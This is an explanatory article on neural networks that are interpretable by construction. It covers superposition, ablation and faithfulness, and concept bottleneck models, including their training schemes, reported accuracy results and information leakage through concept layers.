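# Models built to be interpretable: concept bottlenecks, sparse transformers, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and symbolic state

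## What it means to build a model to be readable

Interpretability research studies how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most of it tries to work out what a network does after it has been trained. A smaller line of work changes the design before training, so that people can read some part of the network directly and the network has to use that part to produce its answer. Such a network is interpretable by construction. Four such designs are concept bottleneck models, weight-sparse transformers, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and models with a symbolic state, and each makes a different part readable.

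### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input list might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output list might hold a score for each animal the photograph could show. Layers of units called neurons compute the output from the input. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

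Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 = 5, so the neuron passes on 5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it passes on 0. The number a neuron passes on is its activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Training runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, without anyone deciding what an individual neuron will respond to.

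The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Attention modules carry information from one token's position to another. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are ordinary layers of neurons, transform the information at a single position. Both read the stream, compute something and add the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

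h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the list the tokens start with. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can separate what each component added to it, but working out what those additions mean is much harder.

### Why a dense network is hard to read

In a dense network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron in one layer affects nearly every neuron in the next. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons have a million weights between them. Tracing these would be tedious but perhaps manageable if each neuron stood for one thing, and often it doesn't. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded that no subtle common property explained all three, because images generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers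 and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an illustrative example from language, a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 relationships that nobody can consider individually.

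The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to argue that when features outnumber neurons, some must share a neuron. Sharing works because few features are present in any one input.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a small network that had to store five features, some more important than others, in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, in directions at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

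Features that share dimensions in a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 instead of 0. The two corners further away give −0.81, which a ReLU turns into 0, and subtracting a small constant before the ReLU removes the 0.31 as well. But if two features are present with an absent one between them, the absent one reads 0.62, which the small constant is not enough to remove. If each feature appears independently in 10% of inputs, any given pair appears together in only 1%, so these errors are rare enough to tolerate. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces can hold far more features per dimension with little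 interference.

It is less certain how far this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues were unsure what would generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for every feature. A shortage of neurons is therefore probably not the only cause of polysemanticity, and adding more may not remove it.

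The individual coordinates of the residual stream also have no fixed meaning. Someone could rotate all of them, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and get a network with identical outputs in which every coordinate means something else. Any meaning in the stream therefore belongs to directions that combine many coordinates, and a researcher has to search for them.

### Explaining afterwards and building it in

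Post-hoc interpretation analyzes a trained network as it is. Some methods vary the input and record how the output changes. Others train a simpler model, called a probe, to detect a property in the activations, or train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation pattern as a combination of a few recurring features. Probes and sparse autoencoders can be very useful, but they are separate models and can misrepresent the network they are meant to explain. A probe may recover the tense of a verb from activations even if no later layer uses it, and a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately.

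In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) separate the two approaches with a causal test. They call a method intrinsic, meaning built-in, if its readable components are part of the computation that produces the output, so that modifying them directly alters that output. Deleting a probe doesn't affect how the model runs, whereas changing a value in a layer that every prediction must pass through can change the prediction.

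Testing only whether a component is on the computation path is too broad, because every working neuron in a dense network passes. The component must also be readable. Some post-hoc methods also work on the computation itself, by altering real components and measuring the effect. Gao and colleagues consider these methods more accurate about local behaviour, but object that their findings are so fine-grained that they rarely add up to an account of the whole model.

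Hybrid designs are also hard to classify. They have a readable layer plus a side channel, which carries information to the output without passing through that layer. Gao and colleagues count them as intrinsically interpretable, with some fidelity traded for performance. That seems generous for a model that sends most of its information through the side channel, since editing the readable layer might change the output very little. It makes more sense to ask how much of the output depends on the readable layer than whether any of it does.

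### The simplest case: an additive model

The generalized additive model, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1986, passes the test with nothing hidden. It predicts by adding up one curve per input:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

Each fᵢ is a smooth function of a single input, learned from data, and f₀ is a constant. Suppose a model predicts wheat yield in tonnes per hectare from rainfall and fertiliser, with f₀ = 3. The rainfall curve gives −1 for a dry season and +1 for a wet one. The fertiliser curve gives −0.5 for none and +0.5 for a full dose. The prediction for a wet season with a full dose of fertiliser is then 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 tonnes per hectare. Plots of the two curves, together with f₀, describe the model completely. Raising the rainfall curve by 0.2 at some point raises every prediction that uses that point by 0.2.

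Now suppose that fertiliser really does nothing in a drought and a great deal in the wet.

| Season | Fertiliser | True yield | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Dry | Full dose | 2 | 2.5 |
| Wet | None | 3 | 3.5 |
| Wet | Full dose | 5 | 4.5 |

The model is off by half a tonne every time, and no choice of curves can make its worst error smaller. In any additive model, fertiliser adds the same amount whatever the weather, but in these fields it adds 0 tonnes in a dry season and 2 in a wet one. This dependence is called an interaction. The usual fix is to add a term for each pair of inputs, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). Here that term would be a small table of corrections of plus or minus 0.5, which makes the fit exact. However, 100 inputs have 4,950 possible pairs, and pairwise terms still can't capture effects that need three inputs at once.

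Words often interact. "Not" makes "good" worse and "bad" better, so it has no fixed contribution that a curve could show. Gao and colleagues therefore describe additive models as too limited for complex language tasks. The newer designs are meant to keep some of the readability of additive models in networks that can represent interactions.

### Names, connections and rules

People want different things from a readable model. A doctor checking an X-ray system may want units that stand for properties she already has words for, such as "bone spurs present". An engineer looking for a fault needs few enough connections to trace from the output back to the input. A physicist might most want a rule that can be worked out by hand.

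The wheat model has all of these properties, mainly because it is tiny. A bigger network can have some without the others. A unit named "bone spurs present" may get its value from millions of dense weights that nobody can follow. A network with few connections may consist of neurons that nobody can name. A person can easily calculate y = a² + sin b without knowing what a and b measure.

Labels need the most care, because a model's design can guarantee its structure but not the truth of its labels. An architecture can force every prediction through a layer of twenty units, but it can't make the unit labelled "bone spurs present" track bone spurs. Swapping the labels on two units would leave every weight and output unchanged, so evidence for a label has to come from experiments. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point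 that labels assigned from structure alone may not match what the components do. Sparse designs have the same weakness, because their features can remain polysemantic, as Gao and colleagues note.

### Ablation and faithfulness

The basic experiment is ablation, which means switching off a part of the model and measuring what changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe two common versions. Zero ablation sets the part's output to 0, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. The choice matters if, for example, a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6. The rest of the network has never received a 0 from that neuron, so a drop in performance after zero ablation may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. Replacing the activation with its average, 5, removes only the variation that carried information.

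Barez and colleagues use ablation to calculate two scores, necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right. If ablating one part lowers this to 18%, the part's necessity is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. If ablating everything except that part leaves 81%, its sufficiency is 81/90 = 0.9. They report that, in practice, a circuit (the set of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

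A low necessity score doesn't prove that a component does nothing. Kadem and Zheng observe that when two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. A component's effect can also depend on interactions with other factors. In the wheat fields, withholding the fertiliser reduces the harvest by 2 tonnes in a wet season and by nothing in a dry one, so no single number measures the fertiliser's importance.

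Ablation is one way to check an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the model's computation. Kadem and Zheng distinguish faithfulness from plausibility because a human expert may find a faithful explanation odd and a false one convincing. Gauderis and colleagues further distinguish explanations that match only the model's outputs from those that also match its internal steps. For example, two programs might multiply whole numbers up to 100, one by repeated addition and the other by looking up answers in a stored table. The explanation "it adds repeatedly" matches the outputs of both programs but the internal steps of only the first. Their outputs differ once someone enters 101, which isn't in the table, so agreement on familiar inputs is fairly weak evidence about mechanism.

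### Where the constraint goes

A designer can try to make a model readable by constraining at least four parts of it. Concept bottleneck models constrain an intermediate layer, requiring its units to stand for concepts with human names and every prediction to pass through them. Weight-sparse transformers constrain the connections by holding most weights at exactly zero. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks constrain the functions by replacing each weight with a learned curve of one variable. Symbolic-state models constrain what the network carries from one step to the next to a memory of discrete, named items. All of these constraints limit the models that training can produce, which usually lowers accuracy or increases computing time, although the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that readable models need not be less accurate.

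Researchers disagree about whether these designs form one family. Gao and colleagues put concept bottlenecks, sparse weights and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks under one heading. Barez and colleagues set concept bottlenecks apart because their constraint is semantic, a list of concepts that people fix in advance, whereas sparsity constrains structure and leaves training free to find its own features. The people who write the list know what each unit is supposed to mean, but they can't include a property they didn't think of. A sparse network may well learn such a property, but someone then has to work out what it is.

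## Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of concepts, such as "bone spurs present", and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Researchers were already recognising faces and animals through lists of attributes in 2009, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) returned to the idea with modern networks and measured whether it still reduced accuracy.

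### The encoder and the predictor

The encoder, g, takes an input x, for example the pixels of an X-ray, and returns k numbers, one for each concept. The predictor, f, takes those k numbers and returns the label:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The hats mark estimates, so ĉ is the model's list of concept values, while c is the list a person recorded. The predictor receives only ĉ. In the knee model of Koh and colleagues, ĉ was ten numbers computed from an image of 512 × 512 pixels.

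To convert an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, the designer resizes one layer to k neurons, one for each concept, and adds a term to the loss (the error that training reduces) to penalise any difference between a neuron's output and the value of its concept. Each training example then needs k concept values as well as a label, but the trained model takes only the image as input.

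Suppose a model grades arthritis of the knee from two concepts, each running from 0 to 1, and has a linear predictor:

severity = 0.2 + 1.5 × spurs + 1.0 × narrowing

For one X-ray, the encoder returns 0.2 for bone spurs and 0.9 for narrowing of the joint space. The severity is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.4. A clinician sees an obvious spur in the image and changes the bone spur value from 0.2 to 1.0. The severity becomes 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.6.

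This replacement, called an intervention, needs no retraining and affects only that X-ray. Interventions can also show how the grade would change if a concept had a different value. Setting spurs to 0 gives a grade of 1.1, so the encoder's original estimate of spurs had added 0.3.

An intervention changes a number inside the model, and its effect on the prediction needn't reflect cause and effect in the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling value could still improve the prediction, even though making a healthy knee swell wouldn't cause arthritis.

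### Three ways to train the two parts

Independent training fits the encoder and the predictor separately. The encoder learns to reproduce the recorded concepts from the images, and the predictor learns to compute the label from the recorded concepts. The predictor doesn't receive the encoder's estimates until the model is in use.

Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, but then fits the predictor to the encoder's estimates, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a weighted sum:

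loss = label error + λ × (sum of the k concept errors)

The designer chooses λ. At λ = 0.01, a concept error adds a hundredth as much to the loss as a label error of the same size, so training will worsen the concept predictions for even a small improvement in the label predictions. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential version.

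The choice between independent and sequential training matters most when someone intervenes. Suppose the encoder always outputs half the true value for spurs, so a knee with a spur value of 1.0 gets 0.5. An independently trained predictor multiplies that by 1.5, so it adds 0.75 to the grade instead of 1.5 and grades the knee too low. A sequentially trained predictor learns to multiply by 3.0 and adds the correct 1.5. But when a clinician replaces the 0.5 with the true value of 1.0, the sequential model adds 3.0, twice what it should, while the independent model adds the correct 1.5.

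Joint training lets the encoder adapt as well, and the encoder may put other useful information into the concept values. This is leakage, the subject of the next section. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 papers, finds no dominant training scheme. It finds independent training usually better for interventions and for limiting leakage, but this training may require concept labels for both halves of the model, and such labels are often unavailable.

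### Knee X-rays and bird photographs

For the knee experiment, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The label was a radiologists' severity grade, which they rescaled to 0 to 3. The ten concepts described bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and hardening of the bone at particular places in the joint. The encoder was a ResNet-18, a standard image network. The predictor was a small three-layer network, so it was harder to read than the linear formula above.

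The bird experiment used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The encoder was an Inception-v3 network, and the predictor was linear.

| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
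| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Unrestricted | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The knee columns give root mean square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake, in grades for the label and in standard deviations for the concepts. The unrestricted model has no concept units, so the last row shows how well linear probes could recover the concepts from its activations. The probes did clearly worse than the layers Koh and colleagues trained on the concepts.

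On the knee task, all three bottleneck versions had slightly lower error than the unrestricted model. On the bird task, their error was 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher. However, the bottleneck models had learned from concept labels that the unrestricted model never received. Koh and colleagues trained another network to predict both the concepts and the label, without requiring it to predict the label from the concepts alone. Its error was 0.425 on knees and 16.2% on birds. Compared with this fairer baseline, the best bottleneck model had slightly lower error on knees but 3.7 points higher error on birds.

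Knees are a favourable case, because radiologists use these very concepts when they assign the grade. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the unrestricted one. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified setting, in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of d inputs and the label is a noisy linear function of k concepts. With enough training data, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to that of a direct model is at most

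((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Excess error is error beyond the unavoidable noise, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the label and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, a label noise variance of 1 and a concept noise variance of 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error of a model without one. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to about 0.5. The derivation assumes the concepts contain everything the label depends on, which is roughly true of the knee grades and much less certain for most tasks.

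Concepts can also make a model less reliant on misleading backgrounds. In another test, the researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The unrestricted model had an error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Black wings occur in many species, so they appeared against many backgrounds, and the background was a poor clue to the concept. Koh and colleagues don't expect every list of concepts to have this effect, and an error rate near 50% is still very high.

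### What interventions gained

To simulate a clinician, Koh and colleagues replaced the encoder's estimates with the recorded values, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections, but it did best when all ten concepts were corrected. We would expect this from the example of the encoder that halves its spur values.

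Accurate predictions before intervention didn't guarantee that intervening would help. In a jointly trained knee model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Interventions were also less effective with a linear predictor than with a three-layer one, even though accuracy before intervention was similar, and the researchers couldn't explain why. This is a drawback for the design because linear predictors are the easiest to interpret.

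Interventions on the bird models were more complicated. The sequential and joint predictors use the encoder's raw concept scores, before their conversion into probabilities, so a person can't simply enter "yes". Koh and colleagues instead set a concept's score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They corrected related concepts together, and used one answer about wing colour to set all the wing-colour units. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, chosen in random order.

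The bird results are probably too optimistic. The corrections came from a table of typical attributes for each species and covered only parts of the bird visible in the photograph. Choosing the right row requires knowing the species, which is what the model is supposed to predict. A birdwatcher working from the photograph would make mistakes, and individual birds differ from their species' typical description. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed neither problem would occur.

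Choosing corrections well may provide part of the remaining gain. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* presents several new procedures that significantly improve accuracy after intervention. Knab and colleagues say tests with real users remain rare, so it is much less clear how well a doctor with limited time would do.

### What concept labels cost

The bird dataset labels each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, about 3.7 million judgements in total. Each judgement came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and some workers called a belly red where others chose rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then kept only the attributes that belonged to at least ten species.

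They also dropped eight of the 18 candidate concepts for knees, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. These concepts had too few positive examples to learn from, and keeping them made the grades less accurate. As a result, a doctor can't use the finished model to check for cysts. Rare findings are often the ones a specialist most wants to check, and they are also the hardest to give their own unit.

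Knab and colleagues split the problem into two tasks: deciding which concepts to use and what they mean, and connecting each concept to patterns in the input. Human annotators did both for Koh and colleagues. Later methods use other neural networks for one or both.

### Adding concepts to a trained network

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start from an existing network and use its embedding, the list of numbers that a late layer computes for an image. To find the concept vector for "stripes", they fit a linear boundary between the embeddings of 50 images with stripes and 50 without, then take the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to annotate the original training data.

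For an embedding e and a concept vector v, the concept's score is (e · v) / (v · v), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. With e = (3, 1) and v = (2, 0), the score is 6/4 = 1.5. A sparse linear predictor, one with many zero weights, then computes the label from the scores.

The new model's predictions depend on its concept scores, so this differs from post-hoc interpretation, despite the name. But the new model replaces the old predictor, so its weights describe its own behaviour and not necessarily that of the original network.

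The loss in accuracy varied widely. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, probably because the 170 available concepts were too few to separate similar categories. On birds, it fell only from 61.2% to 58.8%. Skin lesion models were scored by the probability that they rank a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. With eight concepts, this score fell from 0.963 to 0.947 on one dataset. On a second dataset, which tested whether the model transferred to new images, it fell from 0.821 to 0.736. The paper's claim that the bottleneck matches the original on both datasets seems too generous for the second.

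Concept vectors can also come from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, instead of from example images. CLIP converts a word such as "thorns" into a vector in the same space as its image embeddings, and that vector represents the concept. The words came from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". CIFAR-100 accuracy rose to 60.0%, still ten points below the original model's. CLIP was less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. A hybrid version recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding a side channel.

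A linear predictor also lets people edit the whole model, whereas an intervention corrects only one case. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on misleading data, such as keyboard images that all included a cat, and tested them on images without the cat. Thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and deleted those that made no sense, taking about 34 seconds per model. Average accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas deleting concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Retraining on images from the new setting raised it to 82.4%. This is fairly direct evidence that people can use the readable part of the model, although these volunteers knew more about such models than most users would.

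### Letting language models write the list

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues also automated the choice of concepts. They asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed long phrases, near-duplicates and concepts too similar to a class name, since a concept called "lemon" would not explain why the model answered "lemon".

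CLIP replaced the annotators, scoring how well each concept matched each training image. Training adjusted each concept unit until its activations followed those scores across the dataset. The researchers discarded units whose activations followed CLIP's scores poorly on new images. The predictor was again sparse, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

| Dataset | Concepts | Unrestricted | Sparse predictor without concepts | Label-free bottleneck |
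|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The label-free models were 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points less accurate than unrestricted networks. The middle column shows that making the predictor sparse lowers accuracy even without concepts, and on three of the five datasets, using concepts recovered part of that loss. These results are from 2023 and used networks that were already old. The unrestricted bird models in the three papers had accuracies of 82.5%, 61.2% and 76.7%, so it is safer to compare each paper's gap between bottleneck and unrestricted models than the bottleneck accuracies themselves.

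Generating the list is cheap. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) reports that generating 500 GPT-3 sentences for one class took about five minutes and cost about $0.20. At that rate, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would cost about $200. Oikarinen and colleagues needed at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor for training.

The designer gives up a human check on each concept. A unit named "thorns" learns to match CLIP's scores for thorns, so if CLIP confuses thorns with leaves, the unit probably will too. Knab and colleagues warn that this approach may merely replace the need for annotations with the need for a reliable vision-language model.

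Other methods find the patterns first and name them afterwards. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from a trained network's internal representation and has multimodal language models describe and score them, so the names are guesses about patterns the network had already learned. It then selects some of the concepts for the bottleneck, rebuilds each image's embedding from a few of them, and trains a linear predictor on the result.

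### Accuracy and open difficulties in 2026

Knab and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they don't benchmark models against one another. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) also list the accuracy gap as one of the design's fundamental limitations. They report narrowing it by training the bottleneck model partly on the outputs of an unrestricted linear classifier.

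They also identify a "linearity problem" that lets recent models bypass the concepts. If the concept scores are weighted sums of the embedding and the class scores are weighted sums of the concept scores, then the class scores are just weighted sums of the embedding. For example, if an embedding has two numbers, a linear predictor can recover both from the scores for any two concept directions that aren't parallel, whatever the concepts are called. High accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the concepts matter. Sparse predictors limit this bypass, and Tapli and colleagues remove it by putting a nonlinear layer between the concepts and the classifier.

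Adding concepts can close the accuracy gap, but it makes the model harder to read. Few people would inspect all 4,505 ImageNet concepts, even if each class uses only about 30. Knab and colleagues note that many papers report accuracy without accounting for the size of the concept list, which favours long lists.

Low concept values are ambiguous too. A value near 0 for "outdoors" might mean the photograph was clearly taken indoors, there is little evidence either way, or the relevant part of the scene is out of view. An intervention that sets the value to 0 can't distinguish between these cases, and most current models have no separate way to represent them.

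The most basic limitation is that the encoder remains opaque, because it is still an ordinary dense network. Knab and colleagues call the result "selective interpretability", and the survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) calls such models inherently transparent only "to some extent". An encoder might, for example, learn to score "outdoors" by looking for grass. Comparing its scores with human labels could miss this if nearly all the outdoor test images contained grass and the indoor ones didn't. Explaining why a knee received 0.2 for bone spurs still requires post-hoc methods.

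## Leakage through concept layers

A concept value can carry more information than its label suggests. Suppose two species of bird both have black wings. For "black wings", the encoder outputs 0.91 on photographs of the first species and 0.97 on photographs of the second. Anyone reading the concept layer would take both numbers as a yes. But suppose the predictor computes

score = 100 × (c − 0.94)

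The predictor computes a score of −3 for the first species and +3 for the second. A sigmoid, the usual function for turning a score into a probability, converts these to about 5% and 95%, so the predictor tells the species apart by a property they share. Rounding both concept values to 1 gives both species a score of +6, which removes the difference and the accuracy gained from it.

Leakage is extra information that passes through the concept layer itself, in decimal places that a person would ignore. It can occur even when the encoder gets every concept right. A memory that a model carries from step to step can hold extra information in the same way.

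Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. Suppose the model gives a bird of the first species a value of 0.91 for black wings. A birdwatcher who sees that the wings are plainly black might raise the value to 1, but this moves the score from −3 to +6, and the model switches to the wrong species. Something similar may have happened in Koh and colleagues' jointly trained knee model, whose error rose slightly when they replaced its concept values with the true ones.

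Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be a concept's recorded value, Ĉ the encoder's version of it and Y the label. There is task leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

The recorded value is always 1, so it gives no information about the species, while the encoder's value gives one bit if the two species are equally common. Inter-concept leakage is the same kind of excess information, but about another concept instead of the label. For example, the value for "black wings" might give more information about beak shape than the true wing colour does.

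### Early demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee X-ray models with one concept each, covering all ten concepts. For comparison, they also predicted the severity grade from the recorded value of the same concept. If the concept layer carries only information about its concept, the two predictions should be about equally accurate.

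| Source of concept values | Grade error, one concept | Grade error, all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Recorded values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models did almost as well with one concept as with ten. For the tenth concept, the recorded value gave an error of 0.80 and the jointly trained model gave 0.44, so a unit meant to describe one feature of the knee also encoded much of the information about the grade. The other two schemes had errors fairly close to those from the recorded values, because their encoders are trained without the grade.

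Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a unit. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even with independent training. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers suspected that existing saliency methods were poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

Training the encoder separately reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct label for both was always "no". A second network then predicted from the two concept probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. Without leakage, its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

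Soft concepts are the encoder's probabilities, while hard concepts are plain yes-or-no values. The probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Even when the answer is a firm no, the exact probability therefore contains some information about the image, and the second network learned to use it. This works even if the concepts are meaningless. In another test, the researchers made concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of images, and again predicted whether a digit was odd or even.

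| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels got 99%. Mahinpei and colleagues take the hard column as a sign that even hard concepts can encode more than intended. This isn't leakage under the mutual information definition, because the recorded values themselves contain the information. But it shows that good accuracy is poor evidence that a list of concepts is meaningful.

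Leakage grows when the concept list omits something the label depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive, but gave them concepts for only the first two. Those two determine the label when they have the same sign; otherwise it depends on the third, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. A model using only the true concepts can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy, yet jointly trained bottleneck models exceeded 90%. Each of the two concept units had learned to predict the missing third concept fairly well.

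### Hard concepts

Rounding the concept values is the simplest remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested it on artificial datasets whose concepts reveal nothing about the label. Models with soft concepts reached high accuracy anyway, and rounding reduced it to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

Rounding also discards uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. A doctor would want to know the difference, and the predictor can use it too. To recover some of this uncertainty, the same researchers ran the encoder repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounded the concepts each time and averaged the predictions. Accuracy stayed near 50% on the uninformative datasets but improved on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered.

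Independent training works in a related way, by training the predictor on recorded concept values. When the concepts are yes-or-no, nothing in training leads it to put a threshold at 0.94. The encoder's values may still contain extra information, but the predictor hasn't learned to use it.

Both remedies still depend on a good list of concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified just 47.6% of the birds correctly. Such poor accuracy with an incomplete list is the main practical argument for letting additional information through.

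### Side channels

A side channel gives that information its own route. The predictor receives the concept values plus a further list of numbers, ψ(x), that the network computes from the image without any labels:

ŷ = f(ĉ, ψ(x))

In the example with black wings, both species could then have a concept value of exactly 1, and ψ(x) would distinguish them. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez traced leakage partly to insufficient concept sets, which a side channel can supplement. Their models also predict concepts one after another, so earlier concepts can inform later ones. The language model Steerling-8B also has an unlabelled channel.

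Adding room for unlabelled information doesn't guarantee that the information will go there. Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit to their model with the missing third concept, but it didn't reliably pick up that concept. The two labelled units still carried some information about the concept, although less than before.

A predictor with a large side channel may also learn to ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga addresses this by adding a term to the training loss. For each training image, the method sets all the concepts to their true values, leaves the rest of the layer unchanged and penalises any error in the resulting label. This trains the predictor to combine correct concepts with the side channel. Independent training is the extreme case, in which the predictor learns only from true concept values.

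With this term and 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 concepts, accuracy on birds rose from 47.6% to 73.3%. The concept values were about as accurate as in the independent model, and correcting them improved the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in this model and the independent one. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0.

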